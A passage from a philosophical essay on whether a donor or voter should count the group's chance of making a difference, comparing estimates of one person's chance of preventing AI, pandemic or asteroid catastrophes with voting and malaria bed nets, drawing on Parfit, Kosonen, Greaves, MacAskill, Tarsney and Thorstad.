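
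If only four people are available, an equal share understates what each of them does. The table shows both cases.

| People available (four must stand on the platform) | Her equal share if all of them join | Miners who die if she leaves | People she could save elsewhere | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 lives | 0 | 10 | Go elsewhere |
| Four | 25 lives | 100 | 50 | Join the others |

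Parfit concludes that she should choose the act that results in the most lives saved, however many other people contribute to that result.

The Shapley value, a method of dividing credit, gives the same equal shares. It is the amount a person adds to a group's result by joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join. With five people on the platform, whoever steps on fourth adds 100 lives and the others add none. Each person is fourth in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 lives. As a guide to action, this gives the wrong answer in both rows of the table, though it may be a fair way to divide praise or a reward. It would also overstate each researcher's chance of making a difference in the earlier example of 50,000 researchers.

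One of the five people on the platform should leave, even though the five are certain to succeed. So if the group's chance matters, it can't be because a person should credit herself with whatever the group achieves.

### Kosonen's asteroid

Kosonen gives the group's chance a more limited role. She replies to the No Difference Argument, according to which the donor should ignore the one state of the world in which her gift averts a catastrophe. Kosonen concentrates on the version that compares each option with doing nothing. By that test, a gift to the malaria charity is better than doing nothing, but a gift to prevent the catastrophe isn't.

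Kosonen first objects that the argument depends on a convenient way of dividing up the possibilities. It treats all the ways in which the donor could avert a catastrophe as a single state, no matter how much their results differ. A less arbitrary method would separate states whose outcomes differ in value. But that method has the same fault as naive discounting, since a person using it might ignore even a good chance of averting a catastrophe if that chance consists of many small possibilities.

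The same method can also lead someone to prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen imagines two space programmes that would extend humanity's survival, depending on which of four events occurs.

| Event | Probability | Survival with programme 1 | Survival with programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| E2 | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
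| E3 | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| E4 | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Without a programme, humanity survives for one billion years. Suppose, unrealistically, that the threshold for ignoring a probability is just above 2 percent. Programme 1 has a 2 percent chance of five billion years, which the discounter ignores, and a 3 percent chance of two billion, which she counts, so her expected total is 1.03 billion. Programme 2 has a 1 percent chance of five billion, which she also ignores, and a 4 percent chance of two billion, so her expected total is 1.04 billion. She therefore prefers programme 2, although programme 1 does better if E2 occurs and equally well otherwise.

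Kosonen allows that some other way of dividing the possibilities might avoid this problem. Her more general reply, which she repeats in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), uses the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Each of many defence systems takes few resources to use and is very unlikely to work, but if people use enough of them, at least one will probably succeed.

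Suppose there are 200,000 systems and each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all the operators launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 percent. But if each operator follows Buffon and ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, she considers only the small cost of launching. Nobody launches, and the asteroid hits Earth. This is a case of collective defeat, since every operator wanted to stop the asteroid.

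To avoid this, Kosonen says, discounters must accept what she calls Collective Difference-Making. Before ignoring a small chance, a person must consider other people's choices and ask whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The person might do this by choosing a low enough threshold, or by reasoning as if she had to make everyone's choices herself, one after another. Monton and Nicholas Smith already recommend the second method for one person's choices over a lifetime. They assume that a rational person can commit herself to her own future choices, but an operator can't commit 199,999 strangers to launching.

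On this proposal, the group's chance only determines whether a person may treat her own chance as zero. If she may not, she still has to calculate how much her contribution adds. When all the other operators launch, one more system has about a 1 in 440 million chance of making the difference. With eight billion lives at stake, that is about 18 lives in expectation, which is worth a small sacrifice. Anyone who maximizes expected value would therefore launch without considering the group's chance. The asteroid case is a problem for people who ignore small chances, and Kosonen's proposal gives them a way to solve it.

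She then presents discounters with a dilemma. If they accept the proposal, they can't dismiss the donor, because all the donors together have a good enough chance of preventing a catastrophe. If they reject it, their view is implausible because it leads to collective defeat. She concludes that either way, discounting doesn't undermine the case for reducing existential risk.

Discounters can resist both parts of this dilemma. To show that the group's chance is large enough, Kosonen cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of at least 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion spent on AI safety. Taken at face value, that figure is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so a discounter who uses Buffon's could still ignore it. A discounter may also accept that her rule would work badly if everyone followed it, but deny that this makes it a bad rule for her, since most people will not follow it.

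The proposal treats the asteroid and Pascal's mugging differently, which is one of its attractions. The defence systems succeed or fail independently, so their chances add up. But if a million people pay the same mugger, the chance that at least one of them receives the reward is hardly better than one person's, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Some work on existential risk is like the mugging in this respect. If a thousand people fund a laboratory whose approach has a one-in-a-million chance of being sound, giving more can't raise their combined chance of success above one in a million.

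### Wanting to help and wanting to be the one who helps

Another argument for looking beyond one's own chance starts from what a benevolent person wants. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) define pure benevolence as preferring whatever makes the world better. Someone can want to make a difference without being purely benevolent. For instance, Jacinta sees a drowning child and jumps in before Abdullah, a better rescuer, because she wants to be the one who saves the child.

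Donors may have a less obvious version of this desire. Many people who would rather fund global health than reduce the risk of extinction say they dislike risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explains their choice only if they dislike uncertainty about how much good they themselves will do. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about how well the world will go might have even more reason to prevent catastrophes.

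To see what can go wrong, suppose an agent has two options, A and B, whose results depend on a fair coin. The table, adapted from one of the paper's cases, shows how good the world is in arbitrary units.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Her difference if heads | Her difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

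One way to represent risk aversion is to value each possible difference at its square root, so that each extra unit of good counts for less than the one before. Option A is then worth √10, or about 3.16. Option B is worth half of √30, or about 2.74, so she chooses A. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 30, so B stochastically dominates A. She chooses the worse prospect for the world because she might make no difference with B.

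When two people both choose this way, the result can be certain to be worse than if they had both taken the risk. In another of the paper's cases, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Suppose the safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life, for a net benefit of 1.5 lives. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one will succeed. By the square-root rule, the safe project is worth √1.5, or about 1.22, and the risky one is worth half of √4, or 1. Both men therefore choose the safe project and together achieve the equivalent of saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have been certain to save four.

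This is strong evidence that aversion to risk in one's own impact isn't purely benevolent. Greaves and colleagues don't call it immoral, since they don't assume that only results matter. A person may want her life to be meaningful and feel that a donation that changes nothing wouldn't help. Greaves and colleagues doubt that this attitude is coherent if she hoped to find meaning through benevolence. They also admit that their argument from collective defeat isn't fully conclusive, since people with purely benevolent aims can end up with a bad result too. For example, two friends who both prefer curry may go for pizza because each expects the other to be there.

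Their argument doesn't show that anyone should count the group's chance. Rio and Renzo could avoid the bad result by each trying to maximize the expected goodness of the world, since the risky project saves two lives in expectation and the safe one saves 1.5. The paper proves that if people agree about values and probabilities and all reason this way, nobody has reason to depart from the best combination of acts if the others do their part. The two men could also become averse to risk in what they achieve together. But the authors ask why the group should be just Rio and Renzo and not everyone, and suspect that this line of thought leads back to ordinary benevolence.

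The case also differs from the donor's in its probabilities. Rio and Renzo face even odds, and their risks cancel exactly. Donors can't remove their uncertainty by acting together if the catastrophe was probably never going to happen, so a group that disliked risk in its joint impact might still prefer to fund work against malaria.

### Why a chance she doesn't control should matter

A reader of *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why a person should care about a collective probability when she could compare the probable results of her own options. She chooses only her own act, so if she can't influence what others do, the group's chance doesn't describe the effect of any of her options.

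The asteroid example shows that judging by the group's chance can have an odd result, in which an operator may ignore a larger chance of saving the world but must count a smaller one. If hers is the only defence system, she has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the world. She may ignore it because it is below Buffon's threshold and she is not part of a group with a higher chance. If 199,999 others also launch, her chance falls to 1 in 440 million, but she must count it because the group is almost certain to succeed.

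Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, also came to reject appeals to the group. He now thought that we never need them and that the mistake had been his. Groups don't make decisions over and above those of their members, so a practical theory only has to tell each person what to do, given what she has reason to believe. If neither gunman has any idea that the other is about to fire, each acts wrongly because he has reason to believe that he is shortening a life. Someone with a pint of water should pour it into the cart because it will slightly relieve many people's thirst, but she has no reason to add it if the cart is already full.

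Parfit also asks whether it can matter that a person acts alongside other people rather than nature. Suppose the cart already contains some water when she arrives. Her pint does the same amount of good whether that water came from other altruists or from a rain gutter. Similarly, if a donor's gift lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, it seems irrelevant whether the rest of the reduction comes from other donors or from luck.

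Kosonen mentions several answers to this objection. One is that groups have reasons of their own. If the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, each may have a reason to do her part, even if they have never coordinated and never will. But this answer assumes that the group's reasons carry over to its members, which is the point in dispute.

Another answer comes from rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Kosonen presumes that these include trying to stop the asteroid and reducing existential risks, since everyone would be better off if people accepted such rules. But other people may not accept them. If only two others will come to the platform, a third person who stands there saves none of the miners, and ten people die elsewhere. Parfit raises this kind of objection to any theory that requires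 each person to do her part in the best overall pattern, whatever others will do. He grants that people who ignored their beliefs about others would sometimes do better, but he thinks they would do worse more often. A rule can make an exception for cases where too few people cooperate, but a person applying that exception must again work out what her own act would achieve.

Evidential decision theory links her choice more directly to other people's. On this theory, the best act is the one with the best expected results given that she chooses it, even if it doesn't cause those results. Causal decision theory counts only the results her act causes. If the other operators think much as she does, her decision to launch may be evidence that they will launch too.

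Even a weak connection between the operators' choices can be enough. Suppose one operator believes that the other 199,999 will either all launch or all hold back, and that choosing to launch would make her 0.1 percentage points more confident that they will launch. On the evidential theory, launching raises the probability of survival by about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. Her own system can contribute at most 1 in 20,000. Kosonen also cites an argument by MacAskill and his co-authors that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should generally follow the evidential one. If that theory is right, more depends on her choice, because it is linked to so many others.

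But Kosonen accepts that this answer fails when one person's choice is not good enough evidence of what others will do. If a donor has thought about these arguments for months, her decision may be weak evidence of what people who have never heard of them will do. The same reasoning also applies to costs. If her gift is evidence that a thousand similar people will give, it is also evidence that a thousand gifts will not go to the malaria charity. Under the evidential theory, the chance can therefore rise above the threshold without the gift becoming better value for money.

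Julia Nefsky's account doesn't require any connection of this sort. As Kosonen describes it, a person can help to bring about an outcome even if it would have happened without her. When she acts, the outcome must be undecided, it must be possible for it to depend on whether enough people act in the relevant way, and it must be undecided whether enough of them will. A vote for the better candidate can then help to elect him even if he wins by a million votes. Nefsky thinks this, rather than the tiny chance of being decisive, is the main reason to vote.

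This account explains why many voters feel they took part in a victory, and why there is little point in adding water to a full cart. It may also apply to a donor who pays for part of a shared project. It fits the asteroid case less well, because a system that misses the asteroid adds nothing to the one that hits it. Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply it to that case, and quotes an earlier remark in which Nefsky doubts that such cases are really collective.

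The account also gives the donor no way to measure how strong her reason is. She could save a life by giving the same money to the malaria charity, so she needs to know whether helping to prevent a catastrophe is more important. If she decides by multiplying the stakes by her chance of making a difference, she is using expected value again.

### Which group counts

All these answers depend on whom the group includes. If a donor's gift has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, it takes 100 such gifts to reach Buffon's threshold, assuming that their effects add up. She may therefore ignore her chance if the group has 99 donors, but not if it has 100.

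The law determines who can vote in an election and how the votes are counted. A voter's side is everyone who chooses the same candidate, and the official count shows how many there were. Nobody counts the people working to prevent a catastrophe, and they may disagree about what helps. Two people who both want to prevent nuclear war may take opposite sides on missile defence, because one thinks it protects cities and the other thinks it encourages a first strike. If the group includes everyone with the same aim, some of its members may be undoing each other's work.

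In 1984 Parfit proposed counting the smallest group of people who would have changed the result by all acting differently. This excludes irrelevant people. If two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but he would also have lived if only the gunmen had acted differently, so Astaire isn't one of the killers. However, when five people stand on a platform that needs four to save the miners, the miners die if any two of the five leave. There are ten such pairs, so there is no single smallest group.

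Kosonen also considers limiting the group to people who intend to contribute to the same goal or, on the evidential theory, to everyone who is relevantly similar to the person deciding. Without such a criterion, it is unclear whether to include small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems. If the group is narrow, collective defeat is possible again. Suppose an asteroid is heading for each of a million inhabited planets, and each planet has one defence system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. If they all try, about ten planets should survive. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only themselves and follow Buffon in ignoring so small a chance, none will. But if the group includes everyone in the universe, people may hardly ever be entitled to ignore a small chance, and what a person on Earth should do will depend on choices in distant galaxies.

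A person may also have no idea how many people face similar choices. Kosonen describes someone who thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others do. Either ignoring or counting that probability seems right, because the group is small if she ignores it and may be enormous if she counts it. Kosonen leaves such problems open. She also doesn't settle whether the others must act or only have the opportunity to, or what to do when they disagree about the probabilities. She thinks her dilemma for discounters doesn't depend on these details.

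In his 1988 draft, Parfit thought that having to define the group was a reason not to appeal to the group at all. Some people act in the right way but have no effect, so we can't tell who belongs from behaviour alone. We have to ask whose acts would help. A donor who can answer that question about herself already has an estimate of what her own gift would do.

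## How large one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is

We can't measure how many extinctions past donations have prevented, so any estimate of a new donation's effect has to rest on assumptions. For AI, Kosonen uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions that the risk of catastrophe this century is 0.1 percent and that spending $1 billion would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together, these give the $1 billion a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

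The risk figure is well below what most experts give. A survey published in 2018 asked 352 leading AI researchers about machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert estimates tend to lie between 1 and 10 percent. The share of catastrophes that the money would avert is their own judgement, and no survey supports it.

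### From $1 billion to $10,000

Kosonen assumes that a donor's effect is proportional to her gift. Since $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, the donor's chance of making a difference is a hundred-thousandth of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. (When Greaves and MacAskill discuss whether a single donor is a fanatic, they suppose that the same reduction in risk costs $10 billion, which makes her chance ten times smaller.)

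Greaves and MacAskill think that dividing in this way is roughly right. Organisations that work on these risks accept small gifts and would expand if they received more. A small gift would do less than its share if returns increased with scale, but Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are more likely. In that case, the first $10,000 of the next billion dollars does more than the average $10,000.

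The estimate describes the world of 2021, when only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, and that foundation was spending under $30 million a year. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would still hold if the world were already spending a tenth of its income on the best projects of this kind. As more money goes into the field, the next donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe should fall, unless the risk grows or researchers find better projects to fund.

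Greaves and MacAskill also describe a set of beliefs under which their argument fails. If the risk from AI is only 0.001 percent, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk, then $10,000 has a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing the catastrophe, the same probability that Balfour's Pascal gave the pint of beer. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable but accept that others will dispute this.

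Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, bases a lower limit on the chance of making the difference on labour instead of expert opinion. He asks how much humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years if everybody worked on nothing else, and takes one percentage point as a very safe minimum. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time. If $1 million hires ten people for a year, it buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Multiplying that share by one percentage point gives a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. For $10,000, the chance is 1 in 5 quadrillion.

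This is 500,000 times lower than the figure for AI. Tarsney thinks it is far too pessimistic, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last, and work done now can prevent catastrophes that work done in 500 years can't. He would consider an increase of several orders of magnitude justifiable. For comparison, he cites a 2017 estimate by the careers writer Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If each dollar reduced the risk equally, $10,000 would have a 1 in a billion chance of preventing extinction.

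### Pandemics and asteroids

The pandemic figures come from a paper that Millett and Snyder-Beattie published in 2017, before Covid-19. They used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the method with the highest result, which they consider flawed, and take the geometric mean of the other two, which is about 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk by at least 1 percent of its size. A gift of $10,000 is one 25-millionth of that sum, so its chance of preventing extinction is

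1/22,000 × 1/100 × 1/25,000,000 = 1 in 55 trillion.

Kosonen rounds this to 1 in 50 trillion. The same gift's chance of preventing extinction is 1 in 125 billion if the risk is 1 in 50, and 1 in 1.5 quadrillion if the risk is 1 in 600,000. These estimates may all be too low for a donor who can choose her project, because strengthening health systems in general is an expensive way to prevent extinction.

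Asteroids allow a firmer calculation because astronomers can count them. On average, one at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. But surveys have found all of those in 99 percent of the sky, so the remaining risk for the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. Finding the rest would cost at most $1.2 billion, of which $10,000 is 1/120,000. With the same assumptions as for the Spaceguard Survey (a 1 percent chance that such an impact causes extinction, and a one-twentieth cut in that chance if we see it coming), the gift's chance is

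1/150,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/120,000 = 1 in 36 quadrillion.

When the Spaceguard Survey was looking for large near-Earth asteroids, $10,000 bought about a 1 in 20 trillion chance of preventing extinction. Because the survey succeeded, the same amount now buys a chance 1,800 times smaller.

### Older estimates of the total risk

Estimates of the total risk are older than estimates of what spending can do to reduce it. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates have largely replaced the older ones in the philosophical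 debate, but they too are now outdated, since they predate the AI systems of the last few years.

The three totals also measure different things. A civilization can collapse without everyone dying, and Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive. He told Kosonen that he thinks the risk of extinction is significantly lower than 1 in 6.

If we use Ord's 10 percent for AI instead of 0.1 percent, the donor's chance rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 million. But this assumes that $1 billion would still avert 1 percent of the catastrophes. If the risk is high because the problem is very hard, the money would probably avert a smaller share.

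### Votes, gifts and careers on one scale

A donor's chance depends on how much she gives, so comparing it with a voter's requires choosing an amount. If an hour at the polls is worth $30 to a voter, the equivalent donation is $30. Most donors think in larger sums, and a researcher may give her whole working life. The table scales each estimate in proportion to its cost. It values a career at $4 million, based on 40 years at $100,000 a year, the rate Tarsney uses for hiring people.

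| Estimate | Per $30 | Per $10,000 | Per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extinction risks (Todd) | 1 in 330 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| AI (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 3.3 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 25 million |
| Pandemics (Kosonen) | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 1 in 55 trillion | 1 in 140 billion |
| All existential risks, lower limit (Tarsney) | 1 in 1.7 quintillion | 1 in 5 quadrillion | 1 in 12.5 trillion |
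| Asteroids (Kosonen) | 1 in 12 quintillion | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 1 in 90 trillion |

An average vote in the 2008 presidential election had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, and a typical swing-state vote in 2024 had a 1 in 6 million chance. On the AI estimate, a career is more than twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as the average vote was to decide the election, but only about a quarter as likely as the swing-state vote. A $10,000 gift is about 170 times less likely to make the difference than the average vote, but three times more likely than a vote in Oklahoma in 2016. A $30 gift is about 55,000 times less likely than the average vote.

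Using the same estimate, a defender can say that working on AI risk is about as likely to matter as voting, and a critic can say that it is tens of thousands of times less likely per hour. The defender is comparing 80,000 hours of work with one hour at the polls. If a person votes in 15 presidential elections with an average chance of deciding each, voting takes her around 15 hours and gives her about a 1 in 4 million chance of deciding one of them.

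Another weakness of the career figures is that they value a researcher at what it costs to hire her. She adds much less than that if somebody nearly as good would have taken the job, and she may add much more if she is unusually talented. Only the AI figure and Todd's fall within Wiblin's guess for a talented person's career, which is between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

### How many lives have to count

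Kosonen compares these gifts with giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. That donation would save 2.5 lives. A 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive saves 0.8 lives in expectation, so the bed nets do more for people alive today.

But the result is fairly close, and the 0.1 percent risk behind it is deliberately low. If the risk is about 0.3 percent and $1 billion still averts 1 percent of catastrophes, the two gifts save equally many present lives. If the risk is 5 percent, the gift for AI safety saves 40. These numbers are somewhat too favorable to AI safety, because they assume that the catastrophe would kill everybody and come soon enough to kill people alive now. Even so, the case for work on AI risk does not always depend on future generations, though the case for work on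 pandemics and asteroids clearly does, because on Kosonen's figures a gift to either saves less than a thousandth of a present life.

Kosonen calculates how many future lives must be at stake for each gift to match the bed nets. She divides 2.5 by the gift's chance of success, which gives 25 billion lives for AI. To convert lives into years, she assumes that 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years. The table applies her method to several possible futures, using the unrounded chances for pandemics and asteroids.

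| Lives at stake | AI | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 |
| 12 trillion (another 87,000 years) | 1,200 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| 140 trillion (another million years) | 14,000 | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| 140 quadrillion (another billion years) | 14 million | 2,500 | 3.8 |

The 87,000-year figure is a lower estimate of how long humanity would last if only natural causes could end it, based on how long our species has already survived. A million years is the average lifespan of a hominin species, and the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. None of these futures includes digital minds or space settlement.

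Kosonen concludes that preventing pandemics beats the bed nets if humanity can expect a million more years. That result depends on her rounding, because the unrounded chance of 1 in 55 trillion gives an exact tie at a million years. Preventing asteroid impacts needs about 650 million years (she gives 600 million), so a donor who chooses it over malaria prevention has to expect humanity to have a very long future.

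A gift to AI safety needs far fewer future people to beat the bed nets. Kosonen counts only people who live more than 100 years from now and finds that the gift beats the nets if the risk of extinction stays below 0.38 percent a year, or about 31 percent a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is well below that. If the donor also counts the eight billion people alive today, another 17 billion are enough, about as many as would be born in the next 125 years.

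### Tarsney's worry about minuscule probabilities

Saving humanity from one danger doesn't guarantee it a long future, since something else may destroy it later. And if we died out, another intelligent species might eventually take our place. After either event, it no longer matters whether a donor helped prevent the first catastrophe. Tarsney's model includes the yearly rate of such events, r. He compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with the same sum spent on public health, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts benefits to the far future only from the year 3022.

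Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth and its existence is worth six billion years of healthy life per year. If the gift has a chance p of making the difference, its expected value is roughly

p × 6 billion ÷ r.

With Tarsney's lower limit of p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the gift beats public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or fewer than one such event every 83 million years. He finds this condition extremely demanding, because new intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that.

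In his other model, people start to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of the time, so a long future is worth far more. The gift is then the better choice if such events happen less than once every 7,400 years, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious.

A donor doesn't know which model is right, and when she averages over her uncertainty, the most valuable possibilities account for most of the expected value. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilization becomes so stable that it faces at most one such event every million years. In that future, the gift is worth 47 million times as much as giving to public health. After multiplying by the combined probability of one in a million, it is still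 worth 47 times as much.

The gift has by far the higher expected value. But nearly all of that value comes from a future to which she gives a one-in-a-million chance, and even in that future her money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. The combined probability is 1 in 50 quintillion. Tarsney concludes that on some reasonable views of the world, the gift's advantage may depend on a combination of events with a probability of 1 in a quintillion or less, which is at most a hundredth of the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger paying.

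One reply is that Tarsney chose such a low p on purpose. Todd's estimate is five million times higher, and Tarsney agrees that such a value would make the case for the gift very robust if people settle space. He also accepts that someone who finds both that figure and a large, stable future plausible may be relying on chances of 1 in 100 million or more. With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI (1 in 100 million for $1 million), the gift is the better option even if nobody leaves the Earth, as long as r is below 0.6 percent a year. This ignores the chance that humanity dies out in the thousand years before the model starts. A donor can therefore avoid Tarsney's worry if she has good reason to believe the higher estimates of what money achieves.

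Tarsney offers another answer, based on the theory that people need only avoid stochastically dominated choices. If a donor is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the universe contains, the gift dominates the spending on public health, so she ought to make it. If she is less uncertain, she may choose either. He thinks his own example is close to the borderline, so the gift could have the higher expected value and still be optional.

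### Thorstad's argument that high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing the danger to humanity is often less valuable when the danger is greater. If the risk stays high in every century, people who survive this one will probably not survive for many more, so there is less future to save.

He starts with a simple model from Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. That is five centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent and a thousand at 0.1 percent, so lowering this century's risk by a fixed amount is worth 200 times as much at the lower risk. But halving this century's risk is worth v/2 at either level, and eliminating it is worth only v, the value of one extra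 century.

With Kosonen's assumptions about population, a century is worth 13.75 billion lives. The donor's 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction therefore saves an expected 1.375/r lives, where r is the total risk per century. That is 1,375 lives if the total risk is 0.1 percent and 6.9 if it is 20 percent, compared with 2.5 for the bed nets. The bed nets save more if the risk is above 55 percent. For pandemics, at a total risk of 20 percent, the gift saves an expected thousandth of a life or so.

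A pessimist may object that her money can prevent more catastrophes if the risk from AI is higher. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20 percent risk and $1 billion still averts 1 percent of AI catastrophes. Her $10,000 then saves nearly 700 lives. This is a good answer to the claim that she should give to the malaria charity instead, but it does not refute most of Thorstad's argument. He accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, and denies only that pessimists can easily show that its value is astronomical.

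He also considers ways to make the model more favourable. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but high risk then matters even more, because it makes humanity less likely to reach the best centuries. An act that cut the risk in every future century from 20 percent to 18 percent would still be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The most promising change is to assume the danger is temporary. Ord and others think we live in a "time of perils", in which technology has given us the power to destroy ourselves before we have learned to control it. If we get through, the risk may fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

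| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should try very hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he should focus on enjoying the time he has.

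Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks Ord says too little about how this would happen. For example, a united world would care about everyone, whereas a country now cares mainly about its own people. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of humanity, so unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that as societies grow richer, they will spend more on safety and less on further consumption. Thorstad objects that technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technologies can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

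Thorstad leaves out an argument that matters to people who worry about AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under a single authority able to control the other risks. He says this raises too many questions to settle in one paper. For someone who expects AI either to destroy humanity or to make it safe, the short time of perils in the first column may be the natural assumption.

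A donor also doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose she gives a 1 percent probability to the best case in the table, where the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent, and otherwise expects a 20 percent risk in every century. Her $10,000 for AI safety then saves about 117 lives in expectation instead of 6.9. But about 94 percent of that value comes from the case she considers only 1 percent likely.

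## Whether the chances are well grounded and point the right way

Researchers can check a voter's estimated chance of deciding an election against thousands of past elections. A donor who estimates the chance that her $10,000 will prevent human extinction, by multiplying a guessed risk by a guessed effect, has no such record to check it against, even if the two numbers look alike. She may also be wrong about the direction of her effect, since work meant to prevent a disaster can help cause one.

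### Probabilities with and without evidence behind them

Lewis's defence of small chances stopped at one in a million. Richard Chappell argues that much smaller chances can be acceptable too, using the example of a larger election. Suppose an election matters to N people and each vote has about a 1/N chance of deciding it. If voting is worthwhile in a country of 10 million, it is hard to see why it would stop being worthwhile in a federation of 10 quadrillion, because although each vote is far less likely to decide the election, the result matters to proportionally more people.

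Chappell thinks we can trust the voter's calculation because well-understood models support its probability. If astronomers used equally good models to estimate that a new asteroid survey had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, he would trust that calculation too. He proposes that a tiny probability is suspect only when somebody has more or less made it up, so that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

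Gelman trusted estimates near 1 in a million for the chance that one vote decides an election but called those near 1 in a billion speculative, so the chance is better grounded for a voter in New Hampshire than for one in Oklahoma. People also misjudge risks for which there are plenty of statistics. In an online discussion of small probabilities, one participant put the chance of being struck by lightning on a given day at about 0.001 percent. Another, who would pay $25 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, calculated that this would justify spending $250 on lightning protection that day. He suspected that the true chance, given his location and the weather, was a few orders of magnitude lower.

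One of Lewis's readers suggested a psychological explanation for the distrust of made-up probabilities, and planned to test it but gave up the plan. People are bad at judging very small chances, and con artists can exploit this by describing enormous payoffs, so people may have learned to reject any offer that depends on an unsupported probability. Rejecting such offers would be a sensible defence against strangers who want money. It would be less useful when the estimate comes from somebody with nothing to gain, though a charity that publishes figures about its own work does have something to gain.

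### Shrinking an estimate towards what one already knew

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more formal reason to distrust such estimates. He treats an estimate as one piece of evidence, which people should combine with what they believed beforehand (their prior).

Here is an example with invented figures. A donor knows from experience that $10,000 given to charities of a certain kind saves one life on average, and that their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one life. A new charity claims to save 10 lives for the same money. If the errors in such claims also follow a bell curve, she should take a weighted average of her prior and the claim. The weight of each is one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If the claim's error has a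 standard deviation of 10 lives, the claim gets a weight of 1/100, and her adjusted estimate is

(1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.09 lives.

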